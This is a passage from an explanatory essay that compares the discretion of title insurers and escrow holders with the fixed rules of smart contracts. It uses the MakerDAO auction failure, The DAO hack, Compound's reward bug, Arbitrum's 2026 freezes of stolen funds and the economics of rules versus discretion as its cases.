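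If the loan dated from 2019 and the bank were still in business, she would insist on payment at closing, because a claim would be nearly certain. A garage two feet over the neighbour's boundary is harder. The seller can't fix that by 30 June, so she has to judge how likely a neighbour who has ignored the garage for 20 years is to go to court over it. Land Title Guarantee Company, a Colorado title company, has separate policy additions for problems in the recorded documents, such as the mortgage, and for problems found outside them, such as a garage that a survey might reveal.

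Lenders usually ask for this cover, so it may appear only in the lender's policy. A buyer whose own policy still lists the 1988 mortgage as an exception would have to deal with any claim from the old lender's successor without the insurer's help.

### When a defect appears later

A title search can't find defects that appear in no record, but title insurance can still cover them. The *Sample Owner's Policy of Title Insurance*, a standard form, covers "any defect in or lien or encumbrance on the Title", subject to its exclusions, exceptions and conditions. A smart contract lists the situations in which it will pay, whereas the policy lists those in which it won't, so it can cover a buyer against a defect that nobody foresaw.

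Suppose the previous owner's missing brother returns three years after the closing and proves that he inherited a quarter of the house. The buyer reports this to the insurer. *Title Insurance – The Fine Print*, a guide by the law firm Ward and Smith, explains what the insurer can do next. It can pay the full $400,000 and owe nothing more, or pay the buyer the difference between the value of the house with and without the brother's claim. It can also settle with the brother or fight him in court. Insurers often choose to settle or litigate.

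The insurer makes this choice. *The Interpretation of 7(a) and 7(b) of Title Policies Under Florida Law*, an article in the Florida Bar's journal, describes a common mistake among owners, who believe that a covered defect entitles them to damages whatever the insurer does to fix it. If the insurer buys out the brother for $90,000, the buyer gets a clean title but no payment. A standard policy also caps the payout, so a buyer who lost the whole house to a forged deed after its value had risen to $600,000 would receive at most $400,000.

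### The county offices close

In March 2020, many US county offices stopped recording deeds because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the title industry had no standard terms for this.

The danger lay in what title insurers call the gap, the time between the last search of the records and the recording of the new deed. CATIC, a title insurer, gave the example of a search that covered a town's records up to 9 March, a town hall that closed on 13 March with no reopening date, and a sale completed on 16 March. If one of the seller's creditors recorded a claim before the buyer's deed was recorded, the buyer might have to deal with it. Insurers routinely cover the gap, and a Florida statute that appears in WFG National Title's *Title Insurance In Florida* requires a title insurer that pays out the closing money to do so, except for problems the buyer already knew about. But the gap normally lasts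 from a few days to a few weeks, and nobody had priced one with no end date.

Insurers rewrote their rules within days. Ballard Spahr (2020), a law firm, described several policies introduced in the previous 48 hours. Some insurers agreed to accept remote online notarisation, in which a notary watches the signing over video, even in states with no law allowing it. By 19 March most would let sales close in counties that might not be able to record the deed, and would carry the risk between closing and recording themselves, according to ALTA's *County Closures Causing Gap Coverage Issue* (2020).

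The insurers attached conditions. If a closed recording office still accepted electronic documents, the title agent generally had to file that way. Almost all insurers excluded "hard money" loans, which are short-term loans from private lenders, and most would not insure a house whose title nobody could search. Winstead's *Title Company Closing Procedures (as of 3.27.20)* (2020) reports that on 27 March First American's rules for counties that could not record required the seller and the borrower to sign an indemnity, a promise to cover the insurer's losses. Everyone, including the lender, also had to acknowledge that First American could not estimate a recording date. Lenders who agreed were releasing loan money without knowing when their mortgage would be recorded, presumably because the insurer would pay if another claim was recorded first. Hirschler (2020) found that by 3 April several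 insurers wanted wider indemnities, which moved part of the risk back to sellers and borrowers.

Others tried to keep the recording offices working. The clerk of East Baton Rouge Parish in Louisiana planned to accept documents by post but record nothing until the office reopened. Brent Laliberte, who ran a local title company, told officials that closings could not happen under that plan, and the court changed its order so that the parish would record documents as they arrived and open a drive-through window. Title associations in Ohio and California asked their governors to keep recorders working, and Ohio's asked that they do so at least through a drop box. In Wisconsin, where some 58 counties had limited online searching, the association asked for appointments. ALTA circulated wording that other states could copy and joined the mortgage bankers in pressing for a federal law on remote notarisation,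 according to JD Supra's *E-Signatures and Remote Online Notarization* (2020).

Discretion worked well in this episode, with two reservations. Borrowers with hard money loans, and buyers in counties where nobody could search the records, got little help. The insurers also had time, since a sale can usually wait three days while head office writes a bulletin.

### Zero bids at MakerDAO

MakerDAO had ten minutes. It runs a lending system on Ethereum, and the same pandemic hit it on 12 March 2020.

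Borrowers lock ether in a "vault" and receive Dai, a digital currency meant to be worth $1. A typical vault had to hold ether worth at least 150 percent of its debt. Suppose an owner locked up 10 ether at $200 each and borrowed 1,000 Dai. If ether fell below $150, the program would auction the ether in the vault. At that price, about 6.7 ether would repay the 1,000 Dai, and the owner would get back the other 3.3, less a penalty.

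The auction had no minimum price because its designers relied on competition. They expected that if someone bid 100 Dai for ether worth $1,500, somebody else would bid 200. Most bidders were automated programs, which MakerDAO calls keepers. A bid won if nobody beat it within ten minutes. The limit had earlier been three days, and the reduction angered borrowers afterwards, according to CoinDesk's *For DeFi's Sake, Maker Should Take Blame for Black Thursday Losses*.

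Ether lost 43 percent of its value on 12 March, as Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* records. Ethereum can process only so many transactions at once and favours those that pay the highest fees, so fees rose steeply as people rushed to sell. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), the system's own post-mortem, describes what followed:

1. Vault owners had about an hour to add ether or repay Dai. Many could not get a transaction through in time.
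2. The program opened 4,447 auctions on the contents of around 1,200 vaults.
3. About four keepers were active. The one that the Maker Foundation ran had technical trouble and could not bid properly for several hours. Another ran out of Dai, which had itself become so scarce that it traded at up to $1.13.
4. The other two bid zero, or a tiny fraction above it.
5. When ten minutes passed without a higher bid, the program gave them the ether.

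The oracles were also late in reporting the price of ether. MakerDAO's post-mortem describes the delay as a benefit to owners, who got more time to save their vaults. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) instead lists it among the causes of the failure.

CoinDesk counted 1,462 liquidations, out of 3,994, in which the winner paid practically nothing, and put the loss at $8.325 million. The system and the owners of the collateral shared that loss. In the example, a zero bidder gets ether worth $1,500, so the system loses the 1,000 Dai that the sale should have repaid, and the owner loses the roughly $500 that should have come back. MakerDAO put its own shortfall at more than 5.4 million Dai, and The Block reported that owners received up to $2.5 million less than they might have from working auctions. Together these figures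 come close to CoinDesk's total. MakerDAO found too little evidence to decide whether the zero bidders had planned an attack or just noticed that nobody else was bidding.

### The votes afterwards

MakerDAO did have people with the authority to step in, because holders of its MKR token vote on changes to the system. They acted quickly by the standards of such votes, but only after the ether had gone. On the day of the crash, the foundation proposed longer bidding times to them. A vote that opened on 15 March cut the compulsory delay before changes took effect from 24 hours to four and activated a module for freezing liquidations, according to MakerDAO's *Executive Vote* (2020). The holders also began accepting USDC, a dollar-backed currency, as collateral, so that the system no longer depended only on assets that fell together.

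The code contained a remedy for one of the losses. If an auction raised too little to repay a debt, the program created and sold new MKR, which made existing MKR less valuable. By 29 March it had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai, nearly covering the shortfall. The code had no such remedy for the vault owners' losses. On 6 April the MKR holders voted on whether to draw up a compensation plan, and in September they voted against paying anything, since they would have borne the cost themselves. An owner who had lost everything in a vault therefore had to ask the MKR holders for money, whereas a house buyer with a title policy has a contract that a court will enforce.

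MakerDAO later replaced the auctions with ones in which the price starts high and falls until somebody buys, so a buyer who waits for zero will lose the ether to anyone willing to pay more. According to ChainSecurity's *MakerDAO Liquidations 2.0 Security Audit*, buyers can also borrow the money and repay it within the same transaction, so they no longer need to have Dai ready. Kjaeer (2021), in *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system*, found that the old mechanism had worked well most of the time and that the community seemed to have fixed most of the causes of the March failure.

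### The DAO

Four years earlier, people had gone much further to undo an automatic payment. The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract, in which people bought tokens with ether and voted on what to fund. Anyone who wanted to leave had to split off a "child DAO" and wait. When a holder with 100 ether in the fund split, the program sent the ether and then set the holder's balance to zero. But a recipient that was itself a program could respond to the payment by asking to split again while the balance was still 100.

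Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, compares this to a cash machine that dispenses notes before deducting them from the account. A colleague, Andrew Miller, had warned about flaws of this type in August 2014. In May 2016 Emin Gün Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell University, and two others publicly called for people to stop using The DAO. About three weeks later, on 17 June, a thief took roughly $60 million of ether.

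The DAO's terms gave its code precedence over any description of it in words, so on a literal reading the thief had arguably followed the rules. But the code also delayed him. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, a warning posted the same day, Buterin (2016) pointed out that the ether sat in a child DAO and that nobody could withdraw it for about 27 days, which left time to argue over a response. Buterin first proposed a change that would only freeze the money, but developers dropped it when researchers found that attackers could use it to clog the network. Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers used the same flaw to take much of the remaining ether before the thief could.

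On 20 July Ethereum's developers released a hard fork that moved about 12 million ether, including both the stolen money and what the friendly hackers had rescued, into a contract from which token holders could reclaim it. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that around 85 percent of miners, who ran the network's computers, adopted the change. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the official record, describes a one-off "irregular state change". The fork moved balances without changing Ethereum's rules.

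Five days earlier, Wilcke (2016) had written for the Ethereum Foundation, in *To fork or not to fork*, that "no decision is the right one". Fortune (2016) reported that critics objected that some who lobbied for the fork had money in The DAO. The minority that kept the old version running, now Ethereum Classic, held that a blockchain should record what happened and that nobody should edit it. Sirer says its market value is now far less than 1 percent of Ethereum's.

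The same community later refused to restore Parity's library, although that case involved no thief. The amounts may explain the difference. In the earlier case, the thief had about 5 percent of all ether and another 10 percent was at risk, while the Parity wallets held about half a percent. A hard fork is a kind of override, but it seems to be available mainly when a large part of the community stands to lose.

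### Compound's overpayment

Compound, another lending system on Ethereum, pays users a reward in its own token, COMP, and COMP holders vote on changes to the code. Proposal 62, which changed how the system calculated rewards, passed by 729,781 votes to none and took effect on 29 September 2021. It contained an error that let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. The programmer Kurt Barry, quoted by NewsBTC, traced the error to two places where the code had ">" instead of ">=".

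People noticed within hours, but nobody could stop the payments. According to Compound's documentation, any change takes two days of review, three days of voting and two days of waiting. The delay lets users withdraw their money before a change they dislike takes effect. An emergency "Pause Guardian" could switch off four functions at once, but claiming rewards was not among them.

Proposal 63, which a developer submitted the same day, would have suspended the rewards. Holders approved it by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' programs that claimed COMP automatically. Proposal 64 fixed the error without breaking those programs and took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty update. Meanwhile, another program kept adding COMP to the contract that paid the rewards, raising the amount at risk from 280,000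 COMP to about 480,000, according to Tally, a newsletter on blockchain voting.

Compound (2021) reported in mid-October that users had returned about 163,000 COMP and still held about 200,000 that they should not have received. Tally valued the loss at around $60 million. The returns were voluntary, and Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, first threatened to report people who kept the money to the tax authorities, then called his message "bone-headed" and politely asked for the money back. A bank that credits the wrong account can usually reverse the entry or sue without waiting a week for a vote.

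Tally noted that Compound's competitor Aave had a small group that could bypass the normal procedure. Such a group can act in hours, as one did in 2026 when it froze stolen funds on the Arbitrum blockchain, but its members could be bribed, a risk that opponents of Parity's rescue had raised. Compound's voters had chosen protection against their own governors over speed, and the resulting delay hurt them in September 2021.

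### Were these mere bugs?

A defender of smart contracts could argue that all this was bad programming, which better testing will cure. Bad programming was largely the cause at The DAO and Compound. The DAO's developers meant each holder to withdraw a share once, and Compound's developers meant to pay rewards at the rates the voters had set. A test can catch code that departs from its developers' intent because there is a right answer to compare with. Miller had described The DAO's type of flaw two years before the theft. A trial run of Proposal 62 on one of the affected markets should have produced an obviously absurd payout, and Compound's community responded to the error by discussing that kind of simulation.

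MakerDAO's auctions worked as designed. In October 2019, less than five months before the crash, MakerDAO's *MCD Security Roadmap Update* (2019) announced that the core contracts had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. Two security companies had also audited the system, including its auctions. Trail of Bits' *MC Dai* (2019) lists 14 findings from 13 weeks of work. One, rated low risk, was that people could exploit the auctions by manipulating the order of transactions. On 12 March the highest bid won each auction, as the specification required, even when that bid was zero.

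MakerDAO's failure could still be called a design error. A simulation with a falling price, a congested network and four bidders would have produced bids of zero, and all of those conditions were imaginable. A reserve price would also have helped. But a simulation covers only the conditions somebody puts into it, and there is no complete list of possible conditions to check those against. ChainSecurity's audit of the replacement auctions excluded the choice of settings, which a separate team studied with economic simulations. More simulation makes failures like MakerDAO's rarer, but nobody can know when the simulations have covered enough, whereas testing and proof could in principle eliminate errors like Compound's.

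Testing also cannot fix the errors it misses, and it will miss some. People acting outside the faulty code took 33 days to recover The DAO's money and nine to fix Compound. Sirer expects AI systems to find flaws faster than humans can fix them, which would make thefts like The DAO's more common. Developers can run the same systems on their code before release, so over time they may gain more than thieves do. That would not help with contracts already in use that nobody can change.

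## One case with all three failures: the Kelp funds frozen on Arbitrum in 2026

Parity's customers had nobody to instruct, and Compound's voters had to wait a week, but Arbitrum, a blockchain that runs on top of Ethereum with lower fees, has a small group that can act within hours. In April 2026 the group took stolen money back from a thief. No rule covered the theft, only the thief's signature could move the money, and two sets of innocent people soon claimed it.

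### The theft and the freeze

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that stands for ether its holders have committed to helping secure Ethereum. A bridge, which typically locks tokens on one blockchain and issues matching ones on another, lets people use rsETH on several blockchains. On 18 April 2026 a thief exploited the bridge, which used technology from the company LayerZero, and took about $292 million of rsETH. Other holders' rsETH no longer had enough ether behind it. Aave, a large lending system, was left with as much as $230 million of bad debt, according to yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*.

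Part of the proceeds ended up as ether in an account on Arbitrum. Normally only the thief's key could have moved it. But Arbitrum has a Security Council, a 12-member body elected by holders of the network's ARB token, and any nine members can change the network's core programs without a vote. The council's own account, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), describes how they used that power:

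1. Arbitrum contributors prepared a transaction, and the council checked and signed it.
2. The transaction changed the Inbox, a program on Ethereum that passes instructions to Arbitrum. The new version had an extra function that could send an instruction in another account's name.
3. That function sent an instruction in the name of the thief's account, transferring 30,765.67 ether, worth about $71 million, to a new address.
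4. The transaction restored the Inbox's original code.

The last three steps were a single operation, so they would either all succeed or all fail. Arbitrum did not require the thief's key because it relies on the Inbox to identify the sender. In the house sale, this would be like a county recorder accepting a deed the owner never signed, because the people who run the office had briefly changed the rules on signatures. Ethereum's community had needed 33 days and a split in the network to do something comparable for The DAO.

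The council's post dates the freeze to 11:26 pm New York time on 21 April, while The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit* dates it to 20 April. A time zone mix-up may explain the difference, since 11:26 pm on 20 April in New York was already 21 April in London. Either way, the thief had the money for at least two days, and the council recovered about a quarter of it.

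### Two sets of victims

Under the council's arrangement, only the token holders, known collectively as Arbitrum DAO, could release the ether. Aave led a proposal to send it to DeFi United, a joint recovery effort by several blockchain projects, to help restore the backing of rsETH. Lee reports in *Arbitrum DAO's Bid to Return $71.1 Million in Frozen Kelp Hack Funds* that at one point more than 99 percent of the votes cast were in favour.

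On 1 May a lawyer replied to the proposal on Arbitrum's public forum. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, wrote that he represented families with unpaid court judgments against North Korea, and that a federal court in New York had authorised him to serve legal papers on Arbitrum DAO. The papers included a restraining notice, which a creditor can use to stop someone else from handing over a debtor's property. The families held three judgments:

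| Judgment | What North Korea did | Compensation | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim (2015) | Killed a relative of two US nationals | $30 million | $300 million |
| Kaplan (2016) | Sold weapons to Hezbollah | $38.2 million | $131.3 million |
| Calderon-Cardona (2010) | Supported Japanese terrorist groups | $78 million | $300 million |

These come to about $877 million before interest. The frozen ether would pay roughly 8 percent of that, or about half of the compensation.

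The New York rule that Gerstein quoted forbids anyone who receives such a notice from transferring property if they know or have reason to believe the debtor has an interest in it. The ban lasts for a year unless the creditor is paid or a court lifts it sooner, and ignoring it is contempt of court. If the property belongs to someone other than the debtor, a creditor who named it in the notice, as Gerstein did, must pay the owner for any harm the restraint causes.

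A court could have done little with the ether while it was in the thief's account, because nobody within its reach could move it. Once the council had moved it, the token holders could decide where it went next, and the families had someone to serve with legal papers. Arbitrum was now, in effect, holding disputed property, though unlike an escrow company it had never agreed to do so. In the Summit case, the California title company could disregard an outsider's claim because its duties came from its principals' instructions. Arbitrum DAO had no principals and no instructions about the ether, so it had no similar reason to treat either Kelp's users or the families as outsiders.

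A title company in that position could start an interpleader, which asks a court to decide who gets the money, but the token holders were already voting on what to do with the funds. Not everyone involved was neutral, either. Taylor Monahan, a member of the Security Council, publicly accused the families' law firm of harming people for its own financial benefit. Monahan said the firm had earlier tried to claim funds frozen after a 2023 theft, although the US government had already begun a case expected to return them to the victims.

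### Who owns stolen ether?

The families argued that the ether was North Korean property because the Lazarus Group, a hacking unit of the North Korean state, had stolen it. American courts cannot normally seize a foreign state's property. According to index.vn's *Manhattan court allows transfer of $71 million in ETH from Arbitrum DAO*, the families relied on the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which make exceptions for some victims of terrorism. They relied on public statements, including one from LayerZero, to identify Lazarus as the thief.

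Aave LLC, which develops software for the lending system, asked the court on 4 May to cancel the notice. It argued that "a thief does not own what he steals" (The Block, *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze*, 2026) and that nobody had proved North Korea's involvement. As a fallback, it asked for a quick hearing, with the notice suspended until then. yyctrader's *Aave Asks Court to Vacate Restraining Notice Targeting Recovered Kelp DAO Assets* reports that, if the notice stayed in place, Aave LLC wanted the families to put up at least $300 million in cash, more than four times the value of the ether, to cover the damage from the delay.

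The families must show both that North Korea was behind the theft and that a thief gains an interest in stolen property that creditors can take. Aave LLC needs to defeat only one of these claims, and it seems to have the stronger argument about ownership. If the police find a stolen car in a burglar's garage, they return it to its owner, even if the burglar owes money to somebody else.

The ether is not quite like the car, because the thief took rsETH and the council froze ether, so Kelp's users would have to show that the frozen ether came from the stolen rsETH. Courts often let an owner claim whatever a thief exchanged the stolen goods for, but this is harder when the thief has mixed together money from many victims. The families have waited as long as 16 years for money that North Korea is very unlikely to pay voluntarily, which is a strong reason to let them collect from North Korea,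 but not from the people it robbed.

### The judge's order

The token holders wanted to send the ether to Kelp's victims, but after the notice some feared that voting to do so would make them personally liable. Lee reports that some developers suggested leaving the transfer to an automated recovery contract, which would presumably have let the voters avoid moving the ether themselves. A judge probably wouldn't have seen much difference between the two.

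In May Judge Margaret Garnett let the vote and the transfer go ahead, ruling that nobody who voted for the transfer, started it or took part in it would be violating the notice. In return, Aave LLC agreed that the notice would bind it once it received the ether, as if the families had served it on the company. The order came at about the time a preliminary poll of the token holders closed with 182.2 million ARB in favour, roughly 91 percent of the voting power, according to index.vn's *Arbitrum DAO cleared to move 30766 ETH to Aave LLC*.

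This solved a problem for the court as well as for the voters. A judge can question a company's officers and fine the company, but Arbitrum's token holders are a changing and often anonymous group that would be hard to question or fine. However, the ether would go to a company that had already taken a side, rather than to the court as in an interpleader, so the families would depend on the company to obey the notice.

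Judge Garnett's order "reserves decision on all other matters", so she did not decide who owned the ether or whether the families had to put up $300 million. The poll was not binding, either. The token holders still had to hold a formal vote of about two weeks and then wait about 18 days, according to the timetable for such proposals in *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒. On that timetable, the ether could not have moved before June. It is unclear whether it has moved since, or whether the court has ruled on its ownership. The notice runs until about 1 May 2027 unless a court or the families end it earlier.

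### The argument over the council's power

Most people who replied to the council's forum post approved of the freeze. One argued that waiting for a full vote would have meant losing the money. In his reply, Robby Greenfield compared Arbitrum with Aave, whose token holders could not change its lending settings fast enough after the theft, when Aave had about $8 billion exposed.

Another respondent thought the council had found a sensible compromise between no emergency power and unlimited control by a few people. It froze the money, published what it had done, and left the release to the token holders. The council overrode the rule that only a key can move money, but only to hold the ether and refer the question to someone else, as an escrow holder would.

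The critics mostly accepted this use of the power but worried about future uses. Greenfield pointed out that the extra function could imitate any address, so nothing technical limited it to recovering stolen money. The council removed it immediately, but nine members could put it back. Greenfield asked for a formal framework for when the council may act, and for milestones after which it would give up the power. Other respondents wanted to know who could request a freeze and how soon a vote had to follow. One said there were no published criteria for using the power and Arbitrum had been lucky that the council's intentions were honest.

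That complaint is slightly too strong. Arbitrum's constitution, its token holders' basic rules since 2023, allows emergency upgrades only in a security emergency and requires the council to explain them afterwards. But "security emergency" is a loose term. Arbitrum itself was working normally on 18 April, and the flaw was in a bridge run by someone else. If the term includes any large theft whose proceeds pass through Arbitrum, the council still has to decide how large and how certain the theft must be, and whether it can act against someone who bought the ether without knowing it was stolen.

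The council did not say in its post how it had answered such questions, or whether any authority had asked it to act. index.vn's *Court blocks Arbitrum DAO from releasing $71 million in hacked Ethereum* (2026) reports that the council had coordinated with law enforcement. If so, the council could have answered one of the critics' questions by mentioning this in its post.

Precise criteria would have drawbacks, too. If the rule allowed freezes only above $50 million, for instance, thieves could avoid them by moving $49 million at a time. Requiring a court order would be safer for the innocent buyer but often too slow. Still, the council could say publicly what kind of evidence it requires without setting a threshold. Title insurers did something like this in March 2020, when they announced within days which closings they would insure and on what conditions.

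### The same power, six months later

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. They emptied its internet-connected wallets on ten blockchains, mostly within about 20 minutes starting at 20:05 UTC, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Two companies that trace blockchain payments blamed a North Korean unit.

The stolen tokens could be frozen only if a company controlled them. Tether and Circle issue tokens worth a dollar each and can block any account that holds them. Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so the thieves still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, together worth about $2.4 billion.

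Arbitrum's council could move some of the ether. At 08:08 Hong Kong time on 30 October, about four hours after the main theft, it used the method from April to move 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, together worth about $30 million, out of the thieves' account. In April, the same step had taken at least two days.

It is unclear whether the council had adopted more detailed criteria by then. Five days after the funds were frozen, Brooks (2026) wrote in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* that the freeze raised new questions about who controls the network, so any new rules had evidently not settled the argument.

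This time Arbitrum had a single claimant that could show up and sign papers. On 5 November Binance asked the token holders to return the assets. It said that it had used its own money and an emergency fund to cover its customers' losses, and that, as far as it knew, the assets came from its wallets. Its proposal also dealt with the legal risks that had worried voters in May:

- Three Binance companies would jointly cover any losses of the Arbitrum Foundation, the software company Offchain Labs and the council's members, with no upper limit.
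- New York law and New York courts would govern that promise.
- The process would pause if a court order or similar legal restriction blocked the transfer, unless a court directed otherwise.

A formal vote on such a proposal needs between 150 million and 450 million ARB in favour, depending on how many tokens are eligible. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that 160.6 million ARB had voted in favour by 2 December, against a threshold of 150 million. The vote was due to close on 4 December, followed by a delay of at least 18 days. The council took the assets in four hours, but even if the vote passes, Binance will need at least about seven weeks to get them back.

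The wording of the families' notice also covers any North Korean property that Arbitrum DAO later comes to possess. If the notice is still in force against Arbitrum DAO and the tracing companies are right about who the thieves are, the families could argue that it applies to Binance's ether. Binance would have the same answer as Aave LLC, that the ether never belonged to the thief. But Binance's own proposal would require a pause if the notice restricted the transfer.

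Binance also went to court. On 18 November the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial zone with its own legal system, issued an injunction ordering 18 firms, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, to keep the stolen tokens frozen, according to CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026). The firms therefore no longer had to rely only on their own decision to block the thieves. The order was for $6.5 billion (Varghese, *Binance wins $6.5 billion asset-freezing order from Abu Dhabi court*), and Nagraj (2026) quotes a description of it as one of the largest ever made (*Binance Abu Dhabi mega-injunction 'one of largest freezing orders ever made'*). The court set a further hearing for 1 December.

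An American court had separately authorised the seizure or restraint of more than $1.2 billion of the stolen assets (EconoTimes, *U.S. Court Authorizes Seizure or Restraint of More Than $1.2 Billion*, 2026). The US Justice Department is seeking forfeiture, which would transfer ownership to the government. Some firms may therefore have to answer to courts in two countries about the same tokens. They are companies with lawyers, though, and can ask the courts which one to obey.

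No such firm controls the stolen bitcoin. Binance has sent notices of the Abu Dhabi orders to bitcoin wallets through blockchain transactions, according to Thompson (2026), in *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement*. Noah Doe's side used a similar method to notify the owners of dormant addresses. The notices cannot freeze anything, and a thief has no reason to obey them. But if the bitcoin later reaches an exchange, the notices may make it harder for the exchange to say it had no warning.

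## What discretion costs, and where fixed rules do better

Arbitrum's Security Council could use its power against honest users as well as thieves. Any intermediary that can depart from its instructions poses a milder version of this risk. Discretion also takes time, requires paid staff, and leaves customers unsure beforehand what the decision will be. The incidents described so far probably make fixed rules look worse than they are, because blockchain failures make the news and thousands of uneventful automatic payments do not.

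### The price of deciding case by case

A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argued that the two differ mainly in when somebody works out what the law requires. The author of a rule does this once, before anyone drives. A standard takes less work to write, but drivers, their lawyers and the judge then have to work out what counts as excessive. A rule is therefore usually better when the same situation comes up often, and a standard when it is rare or takes many forms.

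Suppose, with invented figures, that a title insurer often finds old mortgages like the one from 1988. It could write a rule to insure over any mortgage that is more than 30 years old and below $25,000. The claims research and legal work would cost $30,000, and a clerk could then apply the rule for $20 a file. It could instead tell its underwriters to insure over an old mortgage "if the risk is reasonable". That guidance would cost $2,000 to write, but each file would take $160 of an underwriter's time. The two cost the same when

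*30,000 + 20n = 2,000 + 160n,*

which gives *n* = 200 files.

| Files | Cost with the rule | Cost with the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $30,400 | $5,200 |
| 200 | $34,000 | $34,000 |
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $162,000 |

The rule will sometimes cover a mortgage that an underwriter would have refused, or refuse a harmless one that is only 29 years old. If such mistakes cost an extra $40 a file on average, the rule becomes cheaper only after 280 files. If they cost more than $140 a file, the rule never becomes cheaper. But a rule can be detailed. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided, and the insurer could add exceptions for known problem cases.

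He also considers the burden on the people who have to comply. A seller who can read the insurer's rule knows in March whether the old mortgage will hold up a sale in June, while under the standard the seller has to ask and wait.

A smart contract is an extreme kind of rule, because it takes a lot of work to write and very little to apply. The audit of MakerDAO's code took 13 weeks of work, which made sense for a system handling thousands of loans but would be far too much for one house.

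### Promises that someone can reconsider

A rule can be better than discretion even if a wise and honest person could decide every case for free. Until 1977, according to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, discretion seemed to economists at least as good as any rule, since a policymaker could always choose to do what the rule would have required.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that making the best choice available at the time can lead to a worse result than following a fixed rule. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but would build expensive levees to protect any houses already there. People who know this build the houses, and the government builds the levees. The result is worse than if the law had banned the houses. Similarly, cancelling a patent makes an existing invention cheaper, but a government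 that did so regularly would get fewer inventions.

In their model, *S* measures how well things turn out over two periods, *π₁* and *π₂* are the government's decisions, and *x₁* and *x₂* are the public's. People choose *x₁* partly according to the *π₂* they expect. A government that decides only when the second period arrives takes *x₁* as fixed and chooses the *π₂* at which

*∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.*

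At that point no small change in *π₂* would improve the result. A government that could bind itself at the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

*∂x₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁).*

The two governments choose the same policy only if the later decision has no effect on what people do beforehand. Kydland and Prescott stress that the first government considers the whole future, but it cannot change what people have already done in anticipation of its decision. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even when all households are identical, so it does not require a conflict of interests.

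The house buyer's $10,000 deposit works in a similar way. Suppose the buyer finds another house and, leaving the deposit aside, would be $3,000 better off by withdrawing, which would cost the seller $8,000 in lost time. If the seller is certain to keep the deposit, the buyer stays. But if the escrow holder can return deposits in cases of hardship, the buyer may expect to get the money back. Once the buyer has withdrawn, the seller's time is gone, and the holder only decides who gets the $10,000. A kind holder might well return it to a buyer with a sad story. Buyers who expect this will withdraw, each time leaving buyer and seller $5,000 worse off in total, and sellers will stop treating a deposit as a sign of serious intent.

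Ethereum's users faced the flood-plain problem after the theft from The DAO. Returning the stolen ether helped thousands of people, but it also gave later programmers a reason to hope for a rescue. The users' refusal to restore Parity's library made that hope less reasonable, whatever their motives.

This argument applies only when people can anticipate the later decision and change their behaviour because of it. For example, a buyer or seller is unlikely to burn down a house because the escrow holder will ask for new instructions after a fire. Discretion therefore does less damage after an unforeseen event than in a dispute over a deposit, where the parties can anticipate the decision.

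### Stolen deposits and forged instructions

Some intermediaries steal from their clients. Edward Okun owned companies that held money for people selling investment property. These sellers could postpone their tax by leaving the proceeds with an intermediary until they bought another property. Okun defrauded his clients of about $126 million, and in 2009 a federal judge sentenced him to 100 years in prison.

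US insurance regulators still treat theft by title agents as a problem. NAIC's (2026) plan for its title insurance working group includes work on "title agent defalcations", meaning the misuse of money that agents hold for others. One remedy it lists is the closing protection letter, in which a title insurer promises to cover certain losses if its agent steals the money or ignores the closing instructions. The customer then relies on one intermediary to guarantee another. A correctly written smart contract would have stopped Okun by giving him no way to spend the money, though a faulty one can let a stranger take it, as happened at The DAO.

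Outsiders can also steal a payment by forging instructions. A criminal breaks into or imitates the email account of someone involved in a house sale and, shortly before closing, sends the buyer "updated" bank details. The buyer then sends the remaining $70,000 to the criminal. A forged payoff demand can also divert the $150,000 meant for the seller's old bank. In 2024, the FBI's internet crime centre received 21,442 complaints about this general type of fraud, with losses of about $2.77 billion. These figures cover all kinds of business, not only property sales.

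In an ALTA (2026) survey of 449 title professionals, more than half said they spent at least 11 hours a month preventing fraud, including wire fraud and forged documents. Fraudsters also keep changing their methods. In November, ALTA described how criminals had opened bank accounts in a North Carolina law firm's name using a partner's Social Security number. A buyer who checked only that the account was in the firm's name would have found nothing wrong.

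These frauds work because somebody has the authority to accept new payment details. A firm rule, such as requiring a call to a phone number from the original file before any change, would stop many of them. A forged email would have no effect on a program with the old bank's address fixed in its code, although a criminal could still trick the buyer into paying a fake program. But rigid rules can also help the thief. Under American commercial law, a bank that receives a wire transfer can generally rely on the account number without checking that the name matches, whereas a clerk who looked at both might have questioned a mismatch.

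### What title insurance pays out

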